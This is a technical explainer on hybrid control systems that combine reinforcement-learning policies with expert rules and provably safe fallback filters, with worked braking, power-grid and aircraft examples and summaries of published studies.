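# Combining expert rules with reinforcement-learning policies for safety-constrained control

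## What a hybrid controller is and what it is meant to fix

A hybrid controller combines a policy learned from experience with rules that domain experts write. The policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows and adjusts itself to score higher. Engineers use or propose hybrid controllers for power grids, road vehicles, aircraft and communication networks. The rules may determine when the policy acts, serve as an action filter that blocks or alters what the policy proposes, or hand the system to a simpler fallback controller.

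DeepMind (2018) described an early industrial case, a learned controller for large data centres that runs in the cloud and sends instructions to the plant. The local control system checks each instruction against its own constraints, and if an instruction violates them, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the "rules and heuristics" already on site.

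*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes mechanisms that let the main controller's commands through unaltered until safety requires a change. It introduces them with an incident from May 2016, in which the main controller was a person. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. If a learned policy replaces the pilot, the combined system is a hybrid controller.

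### The control loop

At each step of control, the system is in some state. For a car, the state includes its own position and speed and those of the vehicles around it. The controller receives an observation, which is what the sensors report about the state, and issues an action, such as a steering angle or a braking force. The system then moves to a new state, partly by chance. During training, a formula chosen by the designer also gives a reward for each step. A policy is the mapping from observations to actions.

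The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. Where sensors reveal only part of the state, the model gains a set of observations and a function for the probability of each observation in each state. Training looks for the policy that maximises

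$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

the expected sum of discounted rewards over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish.

A safety constraint specifies a set of states that the system must never enter, such as two aircraft within 30 metres of each other. A system can be outside this set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer brake in time. A car heading straight at a wall can still stop if $v^2 \le 2bd$, where $d$ is its distance from the wall, $v$ its speed and $b$ its maximum braking deceleration. Fewer states qualify if the designer also allows for disturbances, such as a wet road that weakens the brakes. The remaining states form the recoverable set, from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe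 against every disturbance that the designer assumed.

### Why combine the two

Training for average reward can favour a manoeuvre that occasionally causes a crash. If the manoeuvre gains one point in every episode but leads to a crash that loses 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes, crashes lower the average reward by only a tenth of a point. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes the same conflict in a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast. A larger crash penalty would change the calculation, but crashes would still have to occur during training for the policy to learn from them, and rare states provide little practice. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda and Namboori, 2026) replaces the plain average with an exponential utility whose single parameter sets how much bad outcomes weigh. This changes which risks training favours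 but does not put any state off limits.

Training also takes place mostly in simulators, which only approximate the real system. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, list the resulting gap between simulated and real performance among the main weaknesses of learned policies.

An engineer can read a hand-written rule and work out in advance what it will do in a given state. But nobody can write rules for every operating scenario, which DeepMind (2016) gave as one reason for turning to machine learning in data centres. Equipment and weather interact in nonlinear ways that formulas and intuition often miss, and a rule set tuned to one building may not suit another.

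*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes hybrid designs as combining a learned policy for speed with a classical controller for robustness. In one of its examples, particle accelerator tuning, the policy gives fast control under normal conditions, and a fallback controller maintains performance as the machine drifts.

### Three different things that people call a safety rule

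A heuristic is a rule drawn from domain knowledge without a proof, such as "brake fully when an obstacle is 20 metres ahead". If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and there is no delay, the formula above shows that this rule works for a stationary obstacle at speeds up to about 64 kilometres per hour. On a wet road that halves the braking, the limit falls to about 46 kilometres per hour. A rule that has worked for years in a car park may therefore fail at main-road speeds.

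A fallback controller that engineers have proved safe may issue the same command, full braking, but its trigger and the argument for its safety are different. The car brakes before $v^2$ reaches $2bd$, with $b$ set to the weakest braking the road could allow and a margin for the delay of one control step. If those assumptions hold, the car stops in time. Hobbs and colleagues call a safety mechanism "assured" only if its output is always verifiably safe, whatever the main controller proposes. The Simplex architecture, an established design that switches from an unverified controller to a certified backup, is attractive because it can provide this assurance without anyone having to verify the neural network.

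*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and considers provably safe methods inapplicable without one. Such a model is often unavailable. Most shields (action filters built from a formal specification) assume known transition probabilities, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that engineers seldom know them. It instead uses a set of possible probabilities and requires the system to meet its specification with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst member of the set.

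A hybrid controller's guarantee may cover reaching a goal but not satisfying constraints on the way there. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback controller that provably reaches a goal region and stays there, and proves that the combination does the same. The paper explicitly states that the method does not detect or prevent constraint violations along the way.

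A constraint in the training objective is weaker than either word, "constraint" or "safety", suggests. Here the designer assigns a cost to undesirable steps, and training maximises expected reward subject to a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a small example of what a limit on mean cost permits. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but in one episode in ten the cost is four times the budget.

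On three simulated navigation tasks with that budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes under standard algorithms had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm, CPO, met the limit on average in the simplest task, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9, while three other algorithms reached about 25. Those three had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they broke even the expected-cost limit. The usual training methods push policies towards the limit but do not guarantee that they meet it. Tightening the constraints did not help in navigation, where return collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. It did help in simulated locomotion, where policies kept their return and their worst episodes stayed within budget.

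A limit on total cost suits some problems. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) gives energy consumption as an example and reserves per-step limits for avoiding accidents. Even its per-step limits apply to expected cost. A rule such as "never enter this state" needs the stricter version in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, which requires the actual cost of every transition to stay below a threshold.

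### Average, observed worst and guaranteed worst

Average performance is the mean over the test episodes. The observed worst is the lowest result in any test so far, and it depends on how many episodes the testers ran and how they chose them. The guaranteed worst is a proven bound that performance cannot fall below under the stated model and disturbances. If those assumptions hold, the true worst case lies between the guaranteed worst and the observed worst. The gap between the two can narrow when harder tests find a lower result or sharper analysis proves a higher bound.

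The gap between the two can be large. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using up to 300,000 episodes. A typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall. A search aimed at difficult starting positions found one after a median of 33 episodes. Of 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell under random testing, so their worst observed results were the same. The targeted search still picked out a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select.

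With plain sampling, it takes at least $1/\epsilon$ trials to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$, as Uesato and colleagues point out. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours. Testing to that standard with one aircraft would take more than 100,000 years of flying.

Engineers therefore search for failures deliberately or try to prove that none exist. The textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, *Algorithms for Validation*, treats sampling-based failure analysis and formal reachability methods as separate families. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims of testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures occur. This kind of testing treats the controller as a black box. According to Stanford AI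 Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, it gives up formal guarantees in order to handle systems too large to verify formally. A search that finds no failures improves the observed worst case but does not prove that the untested cases are safe.

### Two kinds of attack

An attacker can disturb the physical system or falsify what the controller reads. In the car, disturbing the system might mean changing how nearby vehicles move or how strongly the brakes respond, and falsifying readings might mean feeding false values to a distance sensor. A worn brake and a failing sensor have similar effects even when there is no attacker.

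The survey by Schott and colleagues distinguishes false sensor readings, which leave the true state unchanged and do harm only if they change an action, from physical disturbances, which change the next state directly and so affect everything that follows. In a hybrid controller, a false reading can also keep the safeguards from working. Suppose the sensor reports 40 metres when the wall is 20 metres away. The braking rule from earlier does not trigger. Neither does the proved version, if its trigger relies on the same sensor and its proof assumed a correct distance. The same goes for the monitor, which decides at each step whether the learned policy keeps control.

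Researchers usually treat robustness to attack as a worst-case problem, in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward when the attacker picks the most damaging disturbance from an allowed set. The result depends on what that set contains. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. A policy can recover from strong disturbances on open ground, but the same disturbances make crossing the bridge practically impossible, even with unlimited training. A robust policy should take a safer route if one exists, but if the bridge is the only way, no policy can succeed. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the size and timing of the disturbances.

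### What a builder or reviewer has to ask

To be usable, a claim about what the rules guarantee must specify the property, the states from which it holds, and the model and disturbances that the proof assumes. For a heuristic, it is acceptable to say that nothing has been proved, as long as nobody then presents its test record as a guarantee.

The relevant attacker for a hybrid controller is an adaptive one, who chooses disturbances or false readings in response to the whole controller, including its rules. Attacks designed against the learned policy alone may miss weaknesses in the monitor or in the handover of control.

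Do the gains also hold on held-out scenarios, meaning situations that were not used to train the policy or to write and tune the rules? It is easy to overlook the rules. An engineer who adjusts a threshold after watching a controller fail has fitted the rule to that failure, much as training fits a policy to its data. For power-grid agents that combine rules with a learned policy, a scenario is held out only if it was not used in training and the people who write the rules have not seen it.

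## Choosing where the rules act

An expert rule can decide when the policy runs, limit the actions it may choose from, check the action it has chosen, or supply an action for it to adjust. These options differ in which of the policy's mistakes can reach the system and in what the designer must know beforehand. A rule can also block good actions along with bad ones, which lowers performance. Let $a_\pi$ be the action the policy proposes in state $s$, and $a$ the action the controller carries out.

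### Activating the policy only in danger

The simplest arrangement leaves an expert rule in charge and calls the policy only when some measure of danger $\rho(s)$ passes a threshold $\rho_0$:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{expert}}(s) & \text{if } \rho(s) \le \rho_0 \\ a_\pi & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a power grid, $\rho$ might be the load on the busiest line as a share of its limit, and the expert action might be to do nothing. The threshold stops a poor policy from disturbing a grid that is running well. But it gives no protection once the policy is active, which is when the grid has the least room for error. Only the equipment then limits the harm a bad learned action can do.

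The designer needs only a danger measure that rises early enough, not a model of the whole system. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts, its load is growing by 3 megawatts per step, and rerouting power takes four steps to have an effect. If the policy starts running at a threshold of 90 megawatts, the load reaches 102 before rerouting takes effect. With a threshold of 85, the load peaks at 97, but the policy also runs in many situations that would have resolved themselves. With either threshold, the controller misses the chance to take early, cheap measures, such as rerouting at 70 megawatts. If a neighbouring line fails, the load may jump from 80 to 120 megawatts in a single step, passing both the threshold and the limit at once.

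### Cutting the action list in advance

A large grid can offer thousands of switching actions, far more than a policy can easily learn to use. Engineers can shorten the list before training, to a subset $A_{\text{cut}}$ of the full set $A$. The policy then picks the action with the highest learned score $Q(s,a)$ from what remains:

$$a = \arg\max_{a' \in A_{\text{cut}}} Q(s, a').$$

The short list of allowed actions is the same in every state. It can exclude actions that never make sense, but an action that helps in one state and does damage in another stays available in both, so a bad policy can still choose it at the wrong moment. The rule needs no information while the controller runs, but how well it works depends on the scenarios that the engineers used to draw up the list.

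Suppose engineers replay 1,000 past overloads and count how many each switching action clears. Action A clears 700, B clears 450 and C clears 200. Together they clear 999, with some overlap. Action D clears only the remaining one, in which two neighbouring lines were out of service at the same time. D ranks last by number of overloads cleared, so the engineers drop it. The shortened list still handles 99.9% of the replayed cases, and average performance hardly changes. But when the double outage happens again, no action on the list will clear the resulting overload. Further training cannot help, because the policy can no longer choose D.

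More generally, let $F(s)$ be the set of actions that would save the system from state $s$. The cut is fatal in every state where $F(s)$ is nonempty but $F(s) \cap A_{\text{cut}}$ is empty. Engineers can reduce the risk by requiring the short list to keep at least one working action for every replayed case. This would have saved D, but only because the double outage was already in the records. They can also let the controller search the full list when everything on the short list fails, if the emergency leaves time.

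A list of actions can also be too coarse for ordinary operation. Krasowski and colleagues cite a driving study in which a policy that chose from three discrete actions, with the unsafe ones masked, reached its goal less often than a policy that chose from a continuous range and used a different filter. They suspect the three-action list was the reason.

### Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions

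An action filter checks each action against the current state, so it can allow an action now and forbid it a second later. Krasowski and colleagues describe such filters with a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if a check has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. To guarantee safety, the check must never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. A heuristic check can make either mistake, so the filter may let unsafe actions through.

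Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, and rescales the probabilities of the others:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose a policy driving behind a lorry gives accelerating a probability of 60%, holding speed 30% and braking 10%. If accelerating is unsafe, masking removes it and rescales the others to 75% for holding speed and 25% for braking. The controller has to check every action at every step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. If no action passes, the rescaling divides by zero and the controller needs a fallback.

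Masking is harder with continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Krasowski and colleagues scale the full action range down to the safe range. If the full range is −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.2 to 0.2, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.1. This works only if both ranges have the same centre. If everything from −0.2 to 0.9 is safe, the controller can use only −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes most of the safe actions.

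Replacement lets the policy choose freely and then substitutes a safe action $\psi(s)$ if the proposal fails the check:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_\pi & \text{if } \varphi(s, a_\pi) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The substitute for an unsafe action can come from a fallback controller or from a random draw among the verified safe actions. With a fallback controller, the designer needs only a way to check the proposed action and one action known to be safe, so replacement is practical even when there is no time to work out the whole safe set. But the fallback can intervene abruptly. Suppose the car behind the lorry can safely accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, and the policy proposes 1.2. If the fallback is full braking, this small excess triggers an emergency stop. If the policy proposes unsafe actions at nearly every step, the fallback does almost all the driving.

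Projection changes the proposal as little as possible:

$$a = \arg\min_{\hat a} \; \mathrm{dist}(a_\pi, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1.$$

In the same example it turns 1.2 into 1.0. The controller has to solve this optimisation problem at every step, so the designer must express the safe set as constraints that a solver can handle in time. One common way is a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. Another is model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead and requires the plan to end in a state where a known controller can keep the system safe. The problem also requires a meaningful distance between actions, which accelerations have but discrete commands such as "open switch 14" have no obvious equivalent for.

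Because projection stops at the boundary, a bad policy can keep the system there. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting onto the edge of the safe set often left fewer safe actions at the next step, so very few remained after only a few unsafe proposals in a row. Small numerical errors then sometimes left the solver with no solution, and the controller had to reuse an earlier result or call a fallback.

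All three filters still allow the policy to choose poor actions, as long as they are safe. For example, a car that stops on an empty road and stays there passes every check.

### How the three filters compared in tests

In the 2023 version of their paper, Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and stabilizing a quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five standard learning set-ups (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions), each with ten random seeds. All the filters used the same set of verified safe states, so the differences between them come from how each one changes the action. The filters were active during both training and the final tests.

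The pendulum task was too easy to show differences between the methods. On the quadrotor, no filtered policy broke a safety constraint in the final tests, whereas unfiltered TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96. The table gives the mean reward for three of the set-ups; values closer to zero are better.

| Set-up | No filter | Replacement by a random safe action | Replacement by the fallback | Projection | Masking |
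|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

Replacement did best on average over the five set-ups and also intervened less. With SAC, replacement by a random safe action changed 5% of actions, with a reward of −0.15, while projection changed 52%, with a reward of −0.20. But masking was best with TD3 and worst among the filters with continuous PPO, where the standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.11 were about as large as many of the gaps.

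The bottom row shows that a filter can reduce reward. Discrete PPO without a filter had no violations in the final tests and a better reward than any filtered version in the table. Replacement matched that reward, at −0.11, only when training also penalised each intervention.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement as simple and effective, and advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. They base this advice on two stabilisation tasks, with two and six state variables. Their way of checking actions takes too much computation for systems with many more variables, and the methods might rank differently on a harder task. It is also unclear which substitute action is best. In their experiments, random safe actions did better than the fallback with TD3, SAC and discrete PPO, but the fallback did better in an energy-management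 study they cite.

### Trying ranked proposals in a simulator

Where the designer has a good simulator but no formal check, the controller can try out the policy's proposals before it commits to one:

```
for a in the policy's k highest-ranked actions:
    if simulate(s, a, H steps) stays within all limits:
        return a
return fallback(s)
```

Suppose the policy's first choice would leave a power line at 104% of its limit, its second at 98%, and its third at 80%. The controller stops at the first action that passes, so it carries out the second and never simulates the third. A version that simulates all $k$ actions and takes the best would find the third, but it would need more computing time. If one simulation takes 50 milliseconds and the controller has to act within a second, it can simulate at most 20 actions.

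A bad proposal that fails in simulation never reaches the system, but one that passes can still do harm if the simulator is wrong or the trouble starts after step $H$. In the example, if real demand is 3% higher than forecast and the load on the line rises in proportion, the load reaches about 101% instead of 98%. A single simulation covers one course of events, whereas the verified check described above has to cover every disturbance the designer assumed. The fallback also matters because a poor policy may rank $k$ bad actions at the top.

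Krasowski and colleagues describe two similar methods that use a formal check instead of a simulator. In the first, the policy proposes several ranked actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one it can verify, or a random safe action if none passes. The second randomly samples new actions near a rejected one and executes the closest that passes, or uses a fallback if none does. This second method approximates projection without an optimisation solver. Driving planners can select whole trajectories in the same way.

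### Adding a bounded correction to an expert action

The expert can also supply the action itself and leave the policy to adjust it:

$$a = \mathrm{clip}(a_{\text{expert}} + a_{\text{residual}},\; a_{\min},\; a_{\max}).$$

Here $a_{\text{residual}}$ is the learned correction, and the clip function moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. Hobbs and colleagues call this hard clamping and also describe smooth versions, such as the hyperbolic tangent. Clamping ensures that the actuators can carry out the command, but it doesn't ensure that the command is safe.

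It also leaves the correction unbounded. If the expert brakes at −8 metres per second squared and the policy adds +8, the sum is zero, which is well within the range, and the car does not brake. To limit the policy's authority, the designer has to bound the correction separately, with $|a_{\text{residual}}| \le \beta$.

Even a small correction can use up some of the expert's safety margin. The car in the earlier example brakes at 64 kilometres per hour with a wall 20 metres ahead and can only just stop. With $\beta = 1$, the worst correction weakens the braking from 8 to 7. The stopping distance grows to about 22.6 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 22 kilometres per hour. If the expert rule starts braking at 23 metres, the car stops in time even with the worst correction. The designer therefore has to know how much interference the expert controller can tolerate, but does not need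 a check for every action.

A tight bound also keeps the controller close to the expert when the expert is wrong. If the expert only brakes when it should swerve, a correction of one unit will not produce a swerve.

### Corrections during spacecraft re-entry

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) compares corrections of this kind with pure learning. The simulated vehicle descends from 93 to 10 kilometres and slows from 7,378 to about 150 metres per second. The controller acts 14 times a second, steering with two flaps and a set of thrusters. It has to keep the angle of attack (nose up or down relative to the direction of flight) and the bank angle (roll) close to commanded values, and the sideslip angle (nose left or right) near zero.

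The expert controller is a conventional feedback law. Its gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error, change with speed and air pressure. The pure policy commands the flaps and thrusters directly. The additive hybrid adds the policy's output to the expert's command. In the gain-scheduling hybrid, the policy multiplies twelve of the expert's gains by factors between about 0.5 and 2.

Fabisch and colleagues first trained the policies under nominal conditions, where the vehicle and starting attitude were fixed and only the flight path varied. In nominal tests, pure learning and the additive hybrid had the highest peak performance. The gain-scheduling hybrid had a lower peak but still beat the expert, and its training was much more stable from run to run.

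The ranking changed in out-of-distribution tests, which used conditions absent from training. When the starting attitude shifted by up to 10 degrees, pure learning deteriorated badly. In most cases the additive hybrid lost less, and the gain-scheduling hybrid was almost as reliable as the expert. With slower flaps, pure learning held up better than the expert, whose performance dropped sharply once flap bandwidth, a measure of response speed, fell below 14 radians per second (the nominal value was 30). Both hybrids had a median close to the expert's. The hybrids thus kept some of the expert's tolerance of unusual starts, but also its weakness with slow flaps.

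The limits on the policy help explain why the two hybrids behaved differently. The additive correction had the same range as the pure policy's commands, up to the thrusters' full 300 newtons, so a bad correction could cancel the expert's thruster command. The other hybrid could only scale the expert's gains by a factor between 0.5 and 2, so it could not switch off or reverse any part of the expert's law, although doubling a gain can still make a controller oscillate.

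Fabisch and colleagues then trained new policies while randomly varying the vehicle's mass, mass distribution, flap response and starting attitude. They tested the expert, three additive hybrids and three pure policies on 100 sampled combinations of vehicle properties. They left the gain-scheduling hybrid out of this comparison. Each error in the table is a 98th percentile, meaning that 2% of the recorded errors were larger.

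| Controller | Flights completed | Angle-of-attack error | Sideslip error | Bank-angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 79% | 2.96° | 0.57° | 2.35° |
| Additive hybrid | 93–94% | 0.59–0.83° | 0.65–0.85° | 0.87–1.19° |
| Pure learning | 98–100% | 0.80–0.86° | 1.76–2.03° | 1.49–2.57° |

Pure learning completed the most flights, but the additive hybrid generally tracked the commanded angles more closely. Fabisch and colleagues think the expert component limits the hybrid's success rate. Both learned designs also worked the actuators harder, raising the median thruster command from 0.31 newtons for the expert to between 5 and 8.5 newtons. Fabisch and colleagues still consider the additive hybrid the most promising, partly because the vehicle could switch off the learned part in unfamiliar conditions and fly on the expert alone. That benefit depends on a monitor that recognises such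 conditions in time, and the flights in the table did not test one.

The study gives little reason to expect a hybrid to complete more flights than pure learning if the designer can list the likely variations and train on them. The case for a hybrid is stronger when conditions may fall outside that list, provided the expert can handle them.

### An expert correction to a learned command

In a simulated F-18 recovering from a spin, the policy gives the main command and the expert law corrects it. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, use the formula

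$$u = u_{\text{RL}} + \zeta\, u_{\text{SMC}},$$

where $u_{\text{RL}}$ is the learned command to the elevator, ailerons and rudder. The expert term $u_{\text{SMC}}$ comes from sliding-mode control, which drives the tracking error onto a chosen path towards zero and pushes back hard whenever it strays. The factor $\zeta$ is an activation threshold for the expert. It switches to 1 when the error in angle of attack, sideslip or bank exceeds 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, and returns to 0 once the error is small again. A gap between the switch-on and switch-off levels prevents rapid flicker.

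Actuator limits and a safety filter bound the learned command. The stability proof can therefore treat the gap between the learned command and an ideal one as a disturbance of at most $\bar\delta$. With outside disturbances of at most $\bar d$ and a constant part $\epsilon$ in the expert's gain, the proof requires

$$\zeta \epsilon > \bar\delta + \bar d.$$

When $\zeta$ is 0, the left side is zero, so the condition cannot hold. The theorem therefore covers only the periods when the expert correction is on, not those when the error is small and the aircraft relies on the learned policy alone. The derivation also leaves out the control surfaces' deflection limits, although the simulated aircraft has them.

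In the spin-recovery test, the policy alone reached the target angle of attack first, and the hybrid was almost as fast. Sliding-mode control alone took about 8 to 10 seconds longer. The hybrid moved the control surfaces much more smoothly than the policy did. It also helped a partly trained policy, which on its own overshot the target and left the aircraft yawing for a long time. In most of the 1,000 hybrid runs from random starting conditions, the final angle of attack was within half a degree of the 20-degree target.

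Sayyed and Sinha report a single training run for the fully trained policy. Their learned-only controller lacked both the expert correction and the safety filter, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Matching the design to the problem

Builders can combine these designs. A grid controller might use an activation threshold, a short action list and a simulator together. A projection filter needs a fallback for steps where its solver fails. The table lists where each design fits best on its own.

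| Design | Suitable use | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation threshold | Systems that seldom need action and give early warning of danger | Failures that go from normal to critical in one step |
| Pre-cut action list | Very long lists with many useless actions, with time to search the full list if the short one fails | Rare emergencies that need an unusual action |
| Masking | Short lists that the controller can check in full at every step | Continuous actions with an irregular or off-centre safe range |
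| Replacement | Systems with a trusted fallback and a quick check for a single action | Tasks in which an abrupt change of action is costly |
| Projection | Continuous actions for which a barrier function or predictive controller already exists | Switching actions, or too little time to solve the problem at each step |
| Simulate, then select | Slow systems with a fast and accurate simulator | Fast systems, or disturbances that the simulator leaves out |
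| Bounded correction to an expert action | A good expert controller with margin to spare that needs fine adjustment | Situations in which the expert's action is badly wrong |
| Learned scaling of an expert's gains | An expert law with the right structure but imperfect settings | Faults that the expert law cannot handle at any permitted setting |
| Expert correction to a learned command | Manoeuvres that the expert law can complete, but only slowly | Systems that need a guarantee even while the correction is off |

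## What can be proved, and what the proof assumes

An action filter with a sound fallback controller can keep a system safe however bad the learned policy is. The proof is only a few lines long because it needs no assumptions about how the policy chooses its actions, only about the fallback, the monitor and the monitor's model.

### The proof by induction

Let $C$ be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraint, and let $R$ be the recoverable set, which lies inside $C$. Write $f(s, a, w)$ for the state that follows $s$ after action $a$ and disturbance $w$. The designer assumes that $w$ always belongs to a set $W$, for example all gusts below a certain speed. If the fallback controller $\pi_f$ can keep the system safe from $s$ against every disturbance in $W$, it can still do so one step later. Therefore

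$$f(s, \pi_f(s), w) \in R \quad \text{for every } s \in R \text{ and } w \in W.$$

The filter lets the policy's action $a_\pi$ through only if every possible next state is recoverable:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_\pi & \text{if } f(s, a_\pi, w) \in R \text{ for every } w \in W \\ \pi_f(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system is in $R$ at step $t$. If the filter accepts the policy's action, the monitor has already checked that the next state is in $R$. If the filter rejects it, the fallback acts, and the next state is in $R$ by the property above. A system that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it, and since $R$ lies inside $C$, it never violates the constraint.

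*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for any filter made up of a fallback, a monitor and a rule for intervening. Continuous time has no "next step", so Nagumo's theorem replaces the inductive step. Under mild conditions, a controller can keep a system inside a closed set if and only if, at every point of the boundary, some available action moves the state along the boundary or back inside.

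### A braking example

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The policy proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared for one control step of 0.1 seconds. The fallback is full braking at 8 metres per second squared.

During the step, the car would cover $20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.1^2 = 2.015$ metres and reach 20.3 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes $20.3^2 / (2 \times 8) = 25.76$ metres. The monitor therefore allows the acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 27.8 metres away. Holding speed for one step requires 27 metres, and braking immediately requires 25.

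Suppose the obstacle is exactly at the limit, so the car accelerates for one step and then brakes fully. If every assumption holds, the car stops just short of the obstacle. The table shows what happens if an assumption is wrong.

| What differs from the assumptions | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No impact |
| The brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared instead of 8 | 12.4 m/s |
| The sensor reads 10 metres too far | 12.6 m/s |
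| Braking starts one step late, while the car coasts | 5.7 m/s |

With the faulty sensor, the obstacle is actually 17.8 metres away when the policy proposes to accelerate, and even immediate braking would end in a collision at 10.8 metres per second. The induction failed when the true distance fell below 25 metres and the car left the recoverable set, several steps before anything looked wrong.

The designer can allow for such errors in advance. With an assumed braking rate of 5, the monitor requires 43.2 metres before it lets the car accelerate, and adding 10 metres for sensor error raises this to 53.2. The larger distance leaves the policy fewer choices even when the road is dry and the sensor works.

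### The premises

The proof assumes that the controller knows the true state, disturbances stay within the assumed bound, the model is correct, the fallback works, and the computer finishes each check in time. None of these assumptions is about the policy, so testing the policy more thoroughly does not support them.

In practice the controller has only an estimate of the state. If the estimate has a reliable error bound, the monitor can check every state consistent with it, as in the allowance of 10 metres above. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned control for machines, adds that the estimate must be recent, since a long enough perception delay can invalidate a guarantee. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that learned components often share design faults, so two copies of a perception system can fail together. Backups that use different algorithms or sensors are therefore preferable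 to duplicates. An attacker may also falsify sensor readings, and some engineers design filters for that case.

The model and the disturbance bound are partly interchangeable. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation between the real system and its model invalidates the guarantee, and suggest including the deviation in the model as uncertainty. The designer still has to choose how much uncertainty to include. Good everyday performance is poor evidence for that choice because, as *Physical AI* notes, small tracking errors do not prove that a model is valid. For example, accurate path tracking in summer does not show how well a car will brake on ice.

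The model also differs from reality because it checks safety only at discrete time steps. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres between checks made every tenth of a second. If the model treats the car as a point, the car could pass through a barrier half a metre thick without either check detecting it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using finer time steps or tightening the constraint by a margin large enough to cover anything that can happen between checks.

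Timing also matters for policies that output a whole sequence of actions at once, because the sequence may be out of date before its last action is due. *Physical AI* describes giving each sequence an expiry time, after which the controller must check it again or use a fallback.

### Where the recoverable set comes from

For the car and the wall, a formula describes the recoverable set. Few systems are so simple. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, one of the two methods that Wang and colleagues compare, computes the largest possible safe set numerically. Let $l(s)$ measure how far state $s$ is from failure, with negative values for states that have already failed. The method calculates

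$$V(s) = \sup_{u} \min_{\tau \ge 0} l(x(\tau)),$$

where $x(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ under the control signal $u$, starting from $s$. This is the closest the system comes to failure under the best possible control, and $s$ is safe if $V(s) \ge 0$. The calculation uses a grid over all state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with their number. With 50 points per variable, a car model with five variables needs about 300 million grid cells. An aircraft model with 16 variables needs more than $10^{27}$.

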